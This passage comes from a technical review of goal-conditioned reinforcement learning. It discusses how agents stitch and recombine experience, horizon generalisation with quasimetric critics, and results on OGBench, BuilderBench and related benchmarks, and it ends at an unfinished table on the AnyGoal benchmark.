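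Another apparent conflict in the table is that deeper networks did not help TD methods on the robot tasks, but a larger critic helped the TD version of C-learning on the grid. The larger critic was four times wider as well as deeper, and Wang and colleagues note earlier findings that TD methods benefit mainly from width.

### A quasimetric critic

A quasimetric is a distance that can differ between the outward and return journeys, but a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Travel times have these properties, so several researchers have built them into critics. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared CRL with contrastive metric distillation (CMD), a related method with a quasimetric critic, on Few-to-Many with three boxes. CMD learned more slowly, succeeded less often and had a wider gap.

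One proposed explanation for the critic's failure to match plain CRL is that the grid is symmetric, so the part of the critic that represents differences in direction has nothing useful to learn. This explanation is plausible but untested. A quasimetric can also represent symmetric distances, so the extra part is unnecessary but not wrong. A researcher could test the explanation by forcing the distance to be equal in both directions while keeping the triangle inequality. If the critic then matched plain CRL, the allowance for direction was the problem. Restoring Sokoban's rule that boxes can be pushed but not pulled would also test the explanation, because the routes would no longer be symmetric.

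Results from mazes suggest that symmetry is not the whole explanation. A path through a maze is equally long in both directions, yet *MSPR* (2026) reports an 80% success rate for QRL, another quasimetric method, on a stitching dataset in which a point moves through a maze. No other baseline that doesn't set intermediate goals scored as high. The comparison with CMD is loose because the two methods learn in different ways. A quasimetric may help in the maze because it has walls, which the block-moving grid lacks.

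Combining a quasimetric with MC learning has worked well on other tasks. *Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances* fits a quasimetric to outcomes observed several steps later and reports better results than existing methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, including tasks with images. Wang and colleagues found that deeper networks also improved a quasimetric version of CRL, except in one ant maze, where that version did poorly.

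### Are grids too simple?

Results from moving boxes on a small grid may be a poor guide to how agents with bodies and cameras behave. The grid has six actions, a reward only at the end and states that repeat exactly. Its agents also choose actions directly from the critic, whereas in most robot tasks a second network, the actor, chooses them and may generalise differently. Wang and colleagues found that enlarging the critic mattered more for pushing an object with a robot arm, but enlarging the actor mattered more in a large ant maze. Experiments on the grid cannot show this difference because its agents have no actor.

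Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also tested only a few methods, and they leave the effects of the actor, exploration and continuous environments to future work. They defend the grid by arguing that stitching is hard to verify in richer domains. If an agent solves a new task with a robot arm, it is hard to tell whether it joined separate experiences or had already seen something very similar. Dash similarly defends small grids because researchers can trace every possible route through them.

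This defence is more convincing for failures than for successes. If TD learning fails with four boxes on a board of 36 cells, no one should assume that it will stitch automatically in a harder environment. But when CRL succeeds on the grid, it may be relying on features that a harder environment lacks, such as interchangeable boxes and a dense set of similar training pairs. The claim that larger networks can replace TD learning depends on these successes, so it needs support from other environments.

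The block-moving experiments do not yet appear to have been independently replicated. Results from 2026 on OGBench's stitching datasets are mixed. Across the datasets without images, *MSPR* lists average success rates of 30% for CRL and 32% and 44% for two ordinary TD methods. HIQL, which combines TD learning with intermediate goals, reached 87%. The modest difference between CRL and the ordinary TD methods is consistent with the grid results, but HIQL's large lead suggests that a specialised algorithm can still help a lot when the data are fixed.

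*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) instead uses TD learning to train a generative model, which proposes states that the agent could reach after the recorded trajectory ends. An imitation policy then trains on these states as additional goals. This improved generalisation across a variety of OGBench's stitching tasks, while the same policy without the added goals struggled in the larger mazes. TD updates can therefore help an agent stitch even if the policy learns only by imitation.

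Dash recommends making grids harder in stages, first with walls and narrow passages and then with several rooms. Changing one feature at a time would show where a result from the open grid stops holding.

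## Training on near goals and testing on far ones

Most of the held-out tasks in the grids and mazes are longer than the training tasks, so a low score may be due to the extra length rather than the new combination.

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) train an agent on starts and goals that are close together and test it on pairs that are far apart. The physics and the observations stay the same, and training covers every state, so only the pairs are new. An agent shows horizon generalisation if learning to reach near goals makes it more successful at reaching far ones. The proofs use a stricter definition, under which an agent that acts optimally for every pair closer than some distance c must also act optimally for every other pair.

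### Why near goals can be enough

The argument relies on a property called planning invariance. Suppose an agent in state s wants to reach a distant goal g, and a planner suggests a waypoint w on the way. The policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether it aims for the goal or for the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

A planning-invariant agent gains nothing from the planner, because it already acts as if it had one. It can still perform badly. For example, an agent that moves at random is planning-invariant because it ignores the goal.

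Agents can get this property from a quasimetric, a distance that can depend on direction. Its rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route is the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric based on the discounted chance of being at the goal. If movement is deterministic and the goal is k steps away, this distance equals k × ln(1/γ), where γ is the discount factor. The distance is therefore proportional to the number of steps, and with γ = 0.9 each step adds about 0.105.

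Suppose the agent always picks the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance. If w lies on a shortest path to g, the distance to g is the distance to w plus the fixed distance from w to g. An action best for reaching w is therefore also best for reaching g, and the policy is planning-invariant as long as it breaks ties consistently.

The main theorem extends the agent's competence by repeated doubling:

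1. Assume that the agent acts optimally for every pair within distance c.
2. Take a start and a goal up to 2c apart. A waypoint halfway along a shortest path is within c of both.
3. The agent knows the right first action for reaching the waypoint. By planning invariance it takes the same action when it aims for the goal, which puts it on a shortest path to the goal.
4. The same argument applies from its new position, and so on until it arrives. The agent therefore acts optimally up to 2c.
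5. Repeating the argument with 2c in place of c gives 4c, then 8c, until it covers the whole environment.

Without planning invariance, a policy that succeeds on near goals may still fail on farther ones. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is perfect for goals up to a given number of steps away but chooses a wrong action for a goal one step further.

Building the triangle inequality into a learned critic encourages horizon generalisation but does not guarantee it either. Suppose a network has learned the correct distance for every pair closer than c and outputs c for all other pairs. These capped distances still obey the triangle inequality, but they make all actions look equally good when the goal is far away. The theorem does not cover this case because its policy uses the true distance.

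### Gaps in coverage and accumulated errors

The first step of the proof requires the agent to reach every nearby goal from every possible start, so in practice the training data must cover the whole environment. For example, an agent in a corridor of 20 segments might never learn to cross one segment in the middle. That segment affects only 2 of the 19 trips between neighbouring segments, so the agent looks competent on short trips. But every trip ten segments long has to cross the middle, so the agent fails all of them.

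Small errors also add up. Myers and colleagues assume that each doubling of the distance multiplies the success rate by a constant, η (not the learning rate here). The first two rows of this table assume that the agent always reaches near goals and that η is 0.8 or 0.5. The third row instead assumes that the agent has an independent 95% chance of completing each leg of the trip, where a leg is the distance to a near goal.

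| Distance, in multiples of a near goal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| η = 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 95% success on each leg | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

Myers and colleagues measure an agent's total reach by adding up its success rates over all distances, and show that this sum is infinite if η stays constant at 0.5 or more. In the third row, the ratio between successive columns falls from 0.95 to 0.66, and the total reach is finite no matter how reliable each leg is. A ratio measured over short distances may therefore be too high for long ones.

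As with unreliable movement in the six-cell grid, the decline in the third row comes only from the number of legs, not from a failure to recombine.

### Mazes and walking robots

Myers and colleagues began with a small maze and 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps each. Only 14% of start-goal pairs had any trajectory between them. One agent used the average travel times in the recordings as distances. A second agent first corrected these distances by repeatedly replacing each one with the shortest total through any waypoint until nothing changed. It generalised almost perfectly to distant goals. The correction is close to a standard shortest-path algorithm, so the result confirms that the idea works when the distances are stored in a table.

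The next experiments replaced the table with neural networks trained by CRL. With critics that measure the straight-line distance between learned codes, η was about 0.5. With CMD-1, a version of the quasimetric method CMD, it was about 0.8, although CMD did worse than plain CRL on the block-moving grid. Methods with a higher η also gained less from a planner that supplied waypoints. Some of this correlation is built in, because an agent's unaided success on distant goals both raises η and reduces the gain from adding a planner.

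The larger tests used simulated robots, which trained on goals up to 10 metres away.

| Robot and setting | Test distances | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant on open ground | 5, 10 and 20 m, among others | CRL with several critics; soft actor-critic, a TD method | some success beyond 10 m, but no method generalised perfectly |
| Ant in an S-shaped maze | 5 and 10, 15 and 30, 25 and 50 m | CRL and CMD-1 | higher η with CMD-1 |
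| Humanoid | the same three pairs | CRL and CMD-1 | higher η with CMD-1 |

Myers and colleagues plot the success rates as curves and use the ratios to compare methods. The ratio between 5 and 10 metres is a useful baseline because both distances are within the training range. If a robot fell over at a constant rate per metre, its ratio between 10 and 20 metres would be the square of this baseline, so a baseline of 0.9 would give 0.81. A much lower ratio would suggest that the robot also has trouble with unfamiliar pairs.

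They also asked why horizon generalisation should matter to users of TD learning, since TD learning should provide it anyway once a table of values has converged. In another maze, they compared two critics trained without TD updates. The one that generalised better to distant goals also had the smaller Bellman error, which is the difference between a value and the estimate that a TD update would replace it with. A suitable critic might therefore help TD learning converge faster.

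Wang and colleagues used a similar test to study network depth. An ant in a U-shaped maze was trained with CRL on start-goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then had to reach goals up to 6 units away on the other side of the wall. With 4 layers it reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest goal. Training in the usual version of this maze includes the test pairs, so running both versions with the same networks would show how much of the remaining failure comes from distance alone.

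In all these robot experiments, the distance limit applies to the goals the program assigns. The agents collect their own data, as on the block-moving grid, so a robot that moves past its assigned goal could add held-out pairs to its training data.

Fixed recordings avoid this problem. Lawson and colleagues trained agents on recorded trajectories that each span at most four maze cells, then tested them on goals at increasing distances along the same routes. Every method's success dropped once the goal was more than four cells away. BYOL-γ's success fell most slowly, but in the largest maze no method reached the furthest goals, which required joining about eight trajectories. Unreliable movement would cause a gradual decline with no particular change at four cells, so a drop that starts there is better evidence of trouble with new pairs of states and goals than a low score on far goals alone.

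### Generating distant goals

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (October 2026) tests the same ability with similar short recordings. It uses a geometric horizon model, a generative model that takes a state and an action and predicts a state a random number of steps ahead. Smaller numbers of steps are more likely, and the average is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The model learns from an equation much like the TD update:

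M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[M(· | s′, a′)]

Here M is the distribution of future states and P is the distribution of the next state. The model learns to generate the recorded next state s′ with weight 1 − γ, and its own prediction from s′ and the next action a′ with weight γ. Its predictions can therefore continue from one trajectory into another.

Looking further ahead requires a larger γ, which puts less weight on recorded states. At γ = 0.998, which looks ahead 500 steps on average, they get only 0.2% of the weight. The new method, TD-Aug, also trains the model on recorded states from later in the same trajectory and continues its predictions from those states. With the settings for these mazes, this raises the weight on recorded states to about 20%.

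An imitation policy then trains on an even mixture of recorded and generated goals. The table shows its success in four mazes where the agent controls a moving point.

| Source of the extra goals | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 26% | 0% | 44% |
| Horizon model trained only on recorded futures | 70% | 28% | 0% | 48% |
| Model that predicts one step at a time | 94% | 51% | 0% | 40% |
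| Horizon model trained only with TD updates | 96% | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| TD-Aug, which combines both kinds of training | 99% | 97% | 54% | 66% |

A model trained only on recorded futures hardly helps in the large maze because it has not learned to predict past the end of a recording. The one-step model can, but its errors accumulate over many predictions. QRL, a quasimetric method that needs no generated goals, scored 89% in the large maze and matched TD-Aug's 54% in the giant one. It scored only 2% in the teleport maze, where some cells send the agent to a random exit.

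Generated goals can also help an MC critic. CRL's average success in these mazes rose from 4% to 36% when the researchers used generated goals only to train its critic.

### Comparing pairs at the same distance

To separate length from novelty, a benchmark needs both familiar and unfamiliar pairs at the same distance. The training data must therefore include some long trips and leave out some short ones. Suppose an agent had these success rates:

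| | Pair seen in training | Pair new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 95% | 93% |
| Long trip | 80% | 50% |

A benchmark that compares only familiar short trips with new long ones would report a gap of 45 percentage points. The full table shows that the agent's score drops 15 points from short to long trips when the pairs are familiar, and another 30 when the pairs on long trips are new. Novelty makes little difference on short trips, so this agent's main problem is the combination of length and novelty.

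The block-moving grid already allows part of this comparison. In the one-box version of Quarters, a box moves between 1 and 7 steps to an adjacent quarter and between 2 and 10 steps to the diagonal one. Each diagonal direction has 81 combinations of start and target cells, and 66 of them have a distance that also occurs in adjacent transfers. At five steps, for example, there are 17 combinations for each adjacent direction and 16 for each diagonal one. Bortkiewicz and colleagues could therefore compare familiar and new pairs of equal length by sorting their one-box results by distance, without training new agents.

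The region-based mazes of Ghugare and colleagues offer a similar opportunity. Myers and colleagues point out that in such a test, a start and goal never paired in training may still be close together, for instance on either side of a boundary between regions.

Several tests with language models separate the effect of longer paths from that of new maps. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found that models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on longer paths. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) includes a test on a larger grid with paths no longer than those in training. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) varies map size and distance to the goal separately. A test of recombination would instead keep the map fixed and withhold particular pairs of start and goal from training.

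Another approach is to keep the test fixed and vary the training distance. *OdorSpaces* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent follows a smell to its source. It compares three agents, trained at distances of up to 7, 9 and 11 metres, on the same tests at 5 to 20 metres. The score is a success rate that gives less credit for detours. The agent trained at up to 7 metres scored 57% at 5 metres, 59% at 9, 45% at 11 and 24% at 20. Training on longer trips generally raised scores on distant targets, even beyond the longest training distance. These results come from a single fire scenario in one simulated apartment.

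The robot-arm experiment in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* comes closest to isolating new combinations. The test tasks require the arm to move several cubes or press a series of buttons. One set of training recordings contains long sequences of these actions, and the other contains only one action per recording, such as moving one cube. An imitation policy averaged 44% on the test tasks after training on the long recordings and 13% after the short ones. The test tasks were the same, so their length cannot explain the difference. The two sets of recordings may differ in other ways, but with TD-Aug the policy reached 52% from the short recordings alone, so they contained much of the experience it needed.

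## Adding robot bodies, contact and images

Several results above come from *OGBench*, a benchmark that tests offline goal-conditioned agents in eight types of environment and includes 85 datasets. Park and colleagues built many of its tasks in series so that researchers can increase the difficulty in steps.

| What changes | Steps |
|---|---|
| Body | a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid in mazes of the same layout |
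| Contact | an ant that walks through a maze or dribbles a ball through it |
| Recordings | long trips, short fragments or random wandering |
| Input | the simulator's variables or images of 64×64 pixels |
| Number of parts | one to four cubes, or 9 to 24 buttons |

Each dataset has five test tasks, and the score is the average success rate across them. A score near 20% can therefore mean that the agent always reaches one goal and never the others. Testing several goals also changes the ranking of methods. In the large ant maze of D4RL, which has a single test task, implicit Q-learning (IQL) beat the quasimetric method QRL 64% to 37% on one dataset. With five goals and new recordings in the same maze, QRL won 75% to 34%.

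Park and colleagues tested six methods: goal-conditioned cloning, CRL, IQL, IVL, HIQL and QRL. IVL is a variant of IQL that learns only state values. HIQL trains two policies from IVL's value function, one to propose an intermediate goal and one to choose actions that lead there. QRL learns a distance between states by pushing random pairs as far apart as it can while holding each recorded step at a length of 1.

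### One maze, three bodies

The point's state consists of 2 numbers, the ant's of 29 and the humanoid's of 69. The longest trips in the mazes take the point about 600 steps, the ant 1,000 and the humanoid 3,000. This table gives success in the medium maze after training on short fragments.

| Method | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 23% | 45% | 29% |
| IVL | 70% | 44% | 12% |
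| IQL | 21% | 29% | 12% |
| QRL | 80% | 59% | 18% |
| CRL | 0% | 53% | 36% |
| HIQL | 74% | 94% | 88% |

Only the IVL and QRL rows fall from left to right, as every row would if a more complex body only made the task harder. The other four methods do better with the ant than with the point, and Park and colleagues list the difficulty of the point mazes as an open question. The point was still harder than the ant in a 2026 result. After training on long trips in the medium maze, the method in *MSPR* reached 54% with the point, 99% with the ant and 67% with the humanoid.

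Part of the reason may be that agents with different bodies learn from different recordings, even though the walls stay in the same places. A scripted controller moved the point, while trained policies moved the ant and the humanoid. The point's actions also had more random noise, and the humanoid's datasets are at least twice as large as the ant's.

Changing the robot's body can reverse the ranking of two methods, so results with one body may not show which method is better for another. In the large maze, again with fragments, QRL beat HIQL by 84% to 13% with the point but lost by 18% to 67% with the ant.

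### Adding a ball

In AntSoccer, the ant has to bring a ball to the goal. The ant and the medium maze are the same as before, and the agent has four times as many recorded steps to learn from. But after training on long trips, HIQL's success rate fell from 96% to 13%, and CRL's fell from 95% to 3%.

Contact with the ball explains only part of the maze's difficulty. HIQL succeeded 58% of the time in an arena without walls, so it can often control the ball. The maze adds turns and longer distances, which give the ant more chances to lose the ball.

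Some of AntSoccer's fragments show the ant walking without the ball and others show it dribbling, so the agent must combine the two to reach the ball and then dribble it. In the arena, this change in the recordings lowered IQL's score from 50% to 2% and HIQL's from 58% to 15%. Cloning's score rose from 5% to 24%, the highest of the six methods.

### Long trips and fragments

The "stitch" maze datasets consist of fragments that each span at most four maze cells, and the longest test tasks require the agent to join up to eight fragments. The "navigate" datasets contain long trips between random goals. For the ant, both datasets have one million steps and use the same test tasks, so test length cannot explain a difference in success between them. Each table entry gives success after training on long trips, followed by success after training on fragments.

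| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Large maze, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 29% → 45% | 24% → 3% | 4% → 24% |
| IVL | 72% → 44% | 16% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| IQL | 71% → 29% | 34% → 7% | 4% → 0% |
| QRL | 88% → 59% | 75% → 18% | 0% → 1% |
| CRL | 95% → 53% | 83% → 11% | 84% → 11% |
| HIQL | 96% → 94% | 91% → 67% | 53% → 28% |

In the giant maze, HIQL fell from 65% to 2%, and all the other methods scored 0% with fragments.

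Park and colleagues conclude that methods that learn the value of the best possible behaviour, such as HIQL, stitch better than methods that learn the value of the recorded behaviour, such as CRL. The comparison between HIQL and CRL supports this, but IQL and QRL also aim to learn the value of the best possible behaviour, and their success rates fell by more than three quarters in the large maze. HIQL and IVL learn their values in the same way, yet with fragments in the large maze HIQL scored 67% and IVL 18%, and HIQL's lead was even larger with long trips. Much of HIQL's advantage therefore seems to come from having two policies. Park and colleagues suggest that each policy generalises better because its task is simpler.

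The rise in the cloning scores suggests that fragments differ from long trips in more than length. In a long recording, the ant heads for one random goal after another, so when the training program picks a much later state as the goal, the recorded action may have had nothing to do with reaching it. A fragment has a single destination, so its actions are probably better examples to imitate.

### From states to images

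Most of the tasks also have a version where the agent sees only an image. This table gives success from states, then from images, on three tasks without fragments.

| Method | Large ant maze | One cube | 3×3 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% → 4% | 6% → 5% | 2% → 0% |
| IVL | 16% → 5% | 53% → 60% | 6% → 21% |
| IQL | 34% → 4% | 68% → 30% | 95% → 1% |
| QRL | 75% → 0% | 5% → 41% | 1% → 1% |
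| CRL | 83% → 84% | 19% → 31% | 3% → 0% |
| HIQL | 91% → 53% | 15% → 89% | 12% → 73% |

IQL's score on the puzzle falls from 95% with states to 1% with images, as one might expect, but HIQL's rises from 12% to 73%. HIQL trains its representation of intermediate goals with an extra signal from the policy, but only in the image version, because the signal did not help with states. HIQL's two scores therefore come from different training procedures as well as different inputs.

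The designers also coloured the maze floor so that the agent can tell from an image where it is, and made the robot arm transparent so that it never hides an object. Agents train for half as many updates on images as on states. On the robot-arm tasks, the training program randomly crops the images to add variety.

Images can also remove information. Agents in the main experiments see one image at a time, which does not show how fast a leg is moving. No method controlling the humanoid from images scored above 1% in any maze. Park and colleagues expect that showing several consecutive images would help. Scores this low cannot be used to rank the methods or judge how well they recombine what they know.

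### More cubes and more buttons

In the Cube tasks, a robot arm moves one to four cubes into a given arrangement. In the recordings, the arm picks up random cubes and puts them down elsewhere. With states as input, IQL scored 68% with one cube, 40% with two, 3% with three and 0% with four.

Some of this decline comes from having more objects, as on the block-moving grid. If the agent had an independent 68% chance of placing each cube, it would complete 46% of two-cube tasks, 31% of three-cube tasks and 21% of four-cube tasks. The two-cube score is close to this estimate, but the three- and four-cube scores are far below it. The tests with more cubes also include swaps and stacks, which require a particular order of moves, so the extra decline could come from planning, the crowded scene or the new arrangements.

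Puzzle tests recombination more directly. It is a version of the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The robot arm has to press the buttons physically, and in the recordings it presses them at random. The order of presses does not matter and a second press cancels the first, so a solution is a set of buttons.

| Puzzle | Button states | Most presses a goal can need | IQL from states |
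|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 512 | 9 | 95% |
| 4×4 | 65,536 | 7 | 26% |
| 4×5 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 14% |
| 4×6 | 16,777,216 | 24 | 12% |

Between the first two rows, the score falls by 69 points although the longest solution gets shorter. Length cannot be the reason. (Presses can produce only 4,096 of the 65,536 states of the 4×4 puzzle from any given start, and the designers made sure that every test goal is among them.)

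The 3×3 and 4×6 puzzles differ greatly in how well they test recombination. The longest tasks take about 800 steps for 24 presses, or roughly 33 steps per press. At that rate, the million recorded steps of the 3×3 puzzle contain about 30,000 presses, enough to visit each button state almost 60 times. Many of the test pairs of start and goal probably occur in the recordings too, so IQL's 95% is weak evidence of recombination. The five million steps of the 4×6 puzzle contain about 150,000 presses, which can reach at most 1% of the button states, so most combinations of colours are new even though each button has had both colours in training.

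Park and colleagues usually got better results when they trained the policy only on goals from the same trajectory as the state, except on the fragment and random-wandering datasets. This makes any success on the larger puzzles more interesting, because the policy depends on its neural network to generalise to some goals that it was never trained to reach from the same start. Park and colleagues call this unsatisfying and would prefer a method that trains on random goals without losing performance.

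### What the recordings contain

The designers generated all the recordings with programs, so they can change one property of the data without changing the task. In one experiment, they varied the random noise in the actions of the expert that moved the cube. An agent learned to move a single cube with 99% success when the data had a suitable amount of noise, but only 6% when it had none. An expert without noise visits few states, so the agent has no examples of what to do after a small mistake.

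This 93-point difference is larger than most of the differences between methods, and it is unrelated to new combinations. A researcher who tested only on the noiseless recordings could have mistaken the agent's failure with two cubes for an inability to combine two familiar moves.

More noise in the data can help or hurt. Each robot-arm task has a second dataset with larger and less regular noise. Training on it raised IQL's success rate from 68% to 99% with one cube but lowered it from 40% to 23% with two. The mazes have a dataset of random wandering, which covers many states but contains few purposeful trips. In the medium ant maze, HIQL's success rate was 96% when trained on the long trips and 37% when trained on the wandering, even though the wandering dataset had five times as many steps.

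### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often report one average for states and another for images, but the two averages may cover different tasks. *MSPR* reports that its own method averaged 67% from states on 12 tasks and 68% from images on five. On those same five tasks, the method averaged 81% from states, 13 points higher than from images.

The table below uses only tasks that each paper tested with both kinds of input. Since the tasks differ between papers, only rows from the same paper are comparable.

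| Method | Tasks | States | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | two ant mazes with fragments | 24% | 46% |
| Cloning with BYOL-γ codes | the same two | 39% | 47% |
| IVL | two ant mazes and five robot-arm tasks | 34% | 38% |
| IVL with dual goal codes | the same seven | 50% | 30% |
| HIQL | two ant mazes and three robot-arm tasks | 52% | 75% |
| *MSPR* | the same five | 81% | 68% |

Lawson and colleagues found that adding their self-predictive representations, BYOL-γ, raised behavioral cloning's average score by 15 points with state inputs but by only about one point with images. Cloning alone scored much higher with images than with states, for reasons that remain unclear. The representations still help in some way with images, since a TD-based alternative lowered cloning's medium-maze score from 67% to 49%, while BYOL-γ scored 68%.

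In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state. In practice, they train a value function that multiplies a code for the state by a code for the goal, then give the goal code to a separate policy. With IVL as the underlying method, this raised the success rate with two cubes from 35% to 60%.

The method's lower average from images comes entirely from two puzzles. On these, plain IVL scored 22% and 65%, while every method with a separate goal code scored 0%. The researchers suspected that the zeros came from how the network receives the goal. Plain IVL stacks the current image and the goal image before processing them, which makes it easy to compare the same button in both. A method with a goal code has to process the goal image separately. When the researchers made plain IVL process the two images separately,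 it also scored 0% on both puzzles. Without this control, the zeros could have been mistaken for a failure to generalise to new button states.

*MSPR* trains its codes by predicting the next state, the return and the action that leads towards the goal. Learning from states, it scored 93% on the 4×4 puzzle, where IQL, the best of the original six methods, had scored 26%. *MSPR* used the same recordings and the same arm, so IQL's low score must have come from its learning method. On the 3×3 puzzle from images, however, *MSPR* scored only 30% and sometimes got stuck repeating the same actions. In the image version of the ant maze, the agent sometimes stopped in a place that looked like the goal but was in another part of the maze.

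The comparison between *MSPR* and HIQL from images is slightly uneven, because only *MSPR* received three consecutive images. With a single image, *MSPR*'s average fell from 68% to 55%. The researchers also reran HIQL with TD updates that use the rewards from three steps before relying on an estimate. With images in the large ant maze, HIQL then scored 81%, up from 53% in the original experiments, while its score with states hardly changed. Much of HIQL's apparent drop in score from states to images therefore depended on how the researchers trained it.

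Apart from the work on BYOL-γ, these papers mainly report results on long trips and random play, so they add little to the earlier comparison of HIQL with diffusion planners on fragments.

### Ranking methods and explaining failures

Park and colleagues wanted realistic and exciting tasks, such as a humanoid finding its way through a labyrinth. As a rule of thumb, they wanted each type of task to have at least one version that the best current method solves 20 to 30% of the time. Such a task is clearly solvable and leaves room for better methods to stand out. Bortkiewicz and colleagues designed their block-moving grid with the opposite aim of leaving as few explanations for a failure as possible.

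A single score shows what the OGBench approach gives up. In the large humanoid maze, HIQL reached 28% after training on fragments. Three other scores each differ from this one in a single respect:

| Change | HIQL's success | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | – |
| long trips in place of fragments | 49% | +21 points |
| ant in place of humanoid | 67% | +39 points |
| medium maze in place of large | 88% | +60 points |

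Each of these changes alone makes the task easier, so all three sources of difficulty matter. But the gains add up to 120 points, and a score of 28% can rise by only 72. The difficulties interact, so stitching doesn't account for a fixed share of the failure. The comparison also suggests that fragments are the smallest of the three problems for HIQL here, even though they are the reason this dataset exists.

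OGBench includes a little-used way to separate the causes of an agent's failures. Each maze and robot-arm task has a version in which the goal contains only the information that counts for success, such as the ant's position without its joint angles. If an agent does much better with this shorter goal, it has trouble working out which parts of the full goal matter. Park and colleagues published no scores for these versions. Replacing the images in a learned world model with the simulator's true variables serves a similar purpose.

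### Simple blocks and hard structures

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) uses only identical cubes, but the structures are hard to build. Each of its 51 tasks is a list of positions that cubes must occupy, and the simulated robot arm is the same model as in OGBench. The agent has no recordings to learn from, but it receives the target structure and can experiment for any number of episodes.

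One of the simpler structures is a T, with one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies directly above the edge of the lower one, 2 cm from its middle, and the structure falls over. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners are then 2.8 cm from the middle and support both upper cubes. Other tasks require counterweights, or temporary supports that the agent has to remove later.

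The researchers tested the language models GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received the positions of the cubes as text and could give commands such as "pick and place", so they didn't need vision or, in most tasks, fine control. In one set-up, the model attempted each task three times and wrote a summary of its mistakes after each attempt. These agents averaged more than 90% on the 23 easy tasks, which need only a sequence of ordinary placements. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, solved two of the 27 hard tasks. These models have since been replaced by newer versions, and each result comes from a single run, so the exact scores matter less than the contrast between easy and hard tasks.

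The easy tasks act as a control, showing that the agents could understand the descriptions and move cubes where they wanted. This rules out two common explanations for failure on the hard tasks. The logs show that on the T, Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying to place the same cube on the unturned base and concluded that at most two of the three cubes could stay up. It mentioned setting a cube at an angle but thought this unlikely to work. The researchers regard this reluctance to experiment as the main problem, although they also saw poor plans and too little use of fine movements such as nudging.

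They also trained agents from scratch with reinforcement learning. To make the simulation fast enough, they removed the arm, leaving only a floating gripper. An agent can then learn to stack two cubes in 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The reward increased as the cubes approached their targets, so the agents did not have to find a rare success by chance. Even so, none of the methods had any success on the harder structures with up to four cubes.

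In a separate experiment, agents explored without any target and met the structures only in the test. The best method completed both one-cube tasks and made some progress with two cubes, but had almost no success with three. This experiment is closer to a test of recombination, since the agent has to apply what it learned from other arrangements. The researchers assume that the agent rarely built the test structures during training, but they do not report checking this.

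BuilderBench therefore does not measure combinatorial generalisation as defined here. Most of its experiments have no fixed training set, and so no joint support from which to withhold a combination. A failure on the T shows that the agent did not discover a trick with a rotated cube, not that it knew the trick and could not combine it with stacking.

### What added complexity buys and costs

The clearest benefit of a more complex benchmark is that it can expose conclusions that hold only in simple worlds, such as grids, or for a single body. In the medium maze, on fragments of the same maximum length, CRL scored 0% with a point and 53% with an ant. QRL led in the point mazes but scored about 0% in the image-based ant mazes.

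Complex tasks also stay useful for longer, because designers can add another cube or a larger maze. Two years after OGBench appeared, newer methods have nearly solved the 4×4 puzzle from state observations, but the best score in the giant ant maze has only risen from 65% to 68%. BuilderBench even includes a few structures that its designers could not build themselves. These tasks will not saturate soon, but a failure on one of them may mean that the structure is impossible to build.

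The most obvious drawback is computing time. One training run on OGBench takes 2 to 5 hours from states and 5 to 12 hours from images on one graphics processor. Testing one method on all 85 datasets, with the recommended number of runs, would take between 1,500 and 3,700 hours. Few groups have the computing power to do that for every variant of a method, so most papers report results on only some of the tasks. Their averages are hard to compare when they choose different tasks.

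It is also harder to verify that a test is new in the intended way. An audit of the D4RL mazes found most of the test pairs in the recordings. OGBench's fragment datasets avoid this problem for longer trips, because no fragment spans more than four cells and so none can contain both ends of a trip longer than that. But because the ant's states are continuous, nobody can tell whether the fragments shared a waypoint or the agent had to bridge two similar states. Nor can anyone tell whether the agent's own movements took it into postures that never appeared in the recordings.

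Puzzle can combine realism with control because its button states are countable, even though the arm's positions are not. *Dual Goal Representations* already includes a version without the arm, in which the agent changes the buttons directly. In that version, an agent that received each board as a list of its distances from 64 random boards learned faster and solved more puzzles than one that received the button states. Both inputs contained the same information, so the form of the input caused much of the difficulty even without a robot. Researchers could withhold the same pairs of button states in this version, the version with an arm and the version with images to see at which step the agent starts to fail.

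## Telling perception failures from dynamics failures

An agent that plans from images must work out where everything is in each image, then predict what each action would do. Researchers can test these abilities separately by training one world model (a learned predictor of what actions do) on images and another on oracle states, the simulator's true variables, such as positions and angles. If the oracle-state model also fails on a new combination, poor perception cannot be the only cause.

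Nam and colleagues use this comparison in AnyGoal, a benchmark from October 2026 that keeps robot arms, contact and images.

### New goals in familiar environments

Each of AnyGoal's four environments has a base task, which supplies the training data, and variants used only for testing. The variants keep the same physics and change only the goal.

| Base task | Variant without object contact | Variants with object contact |
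|---|---|---|
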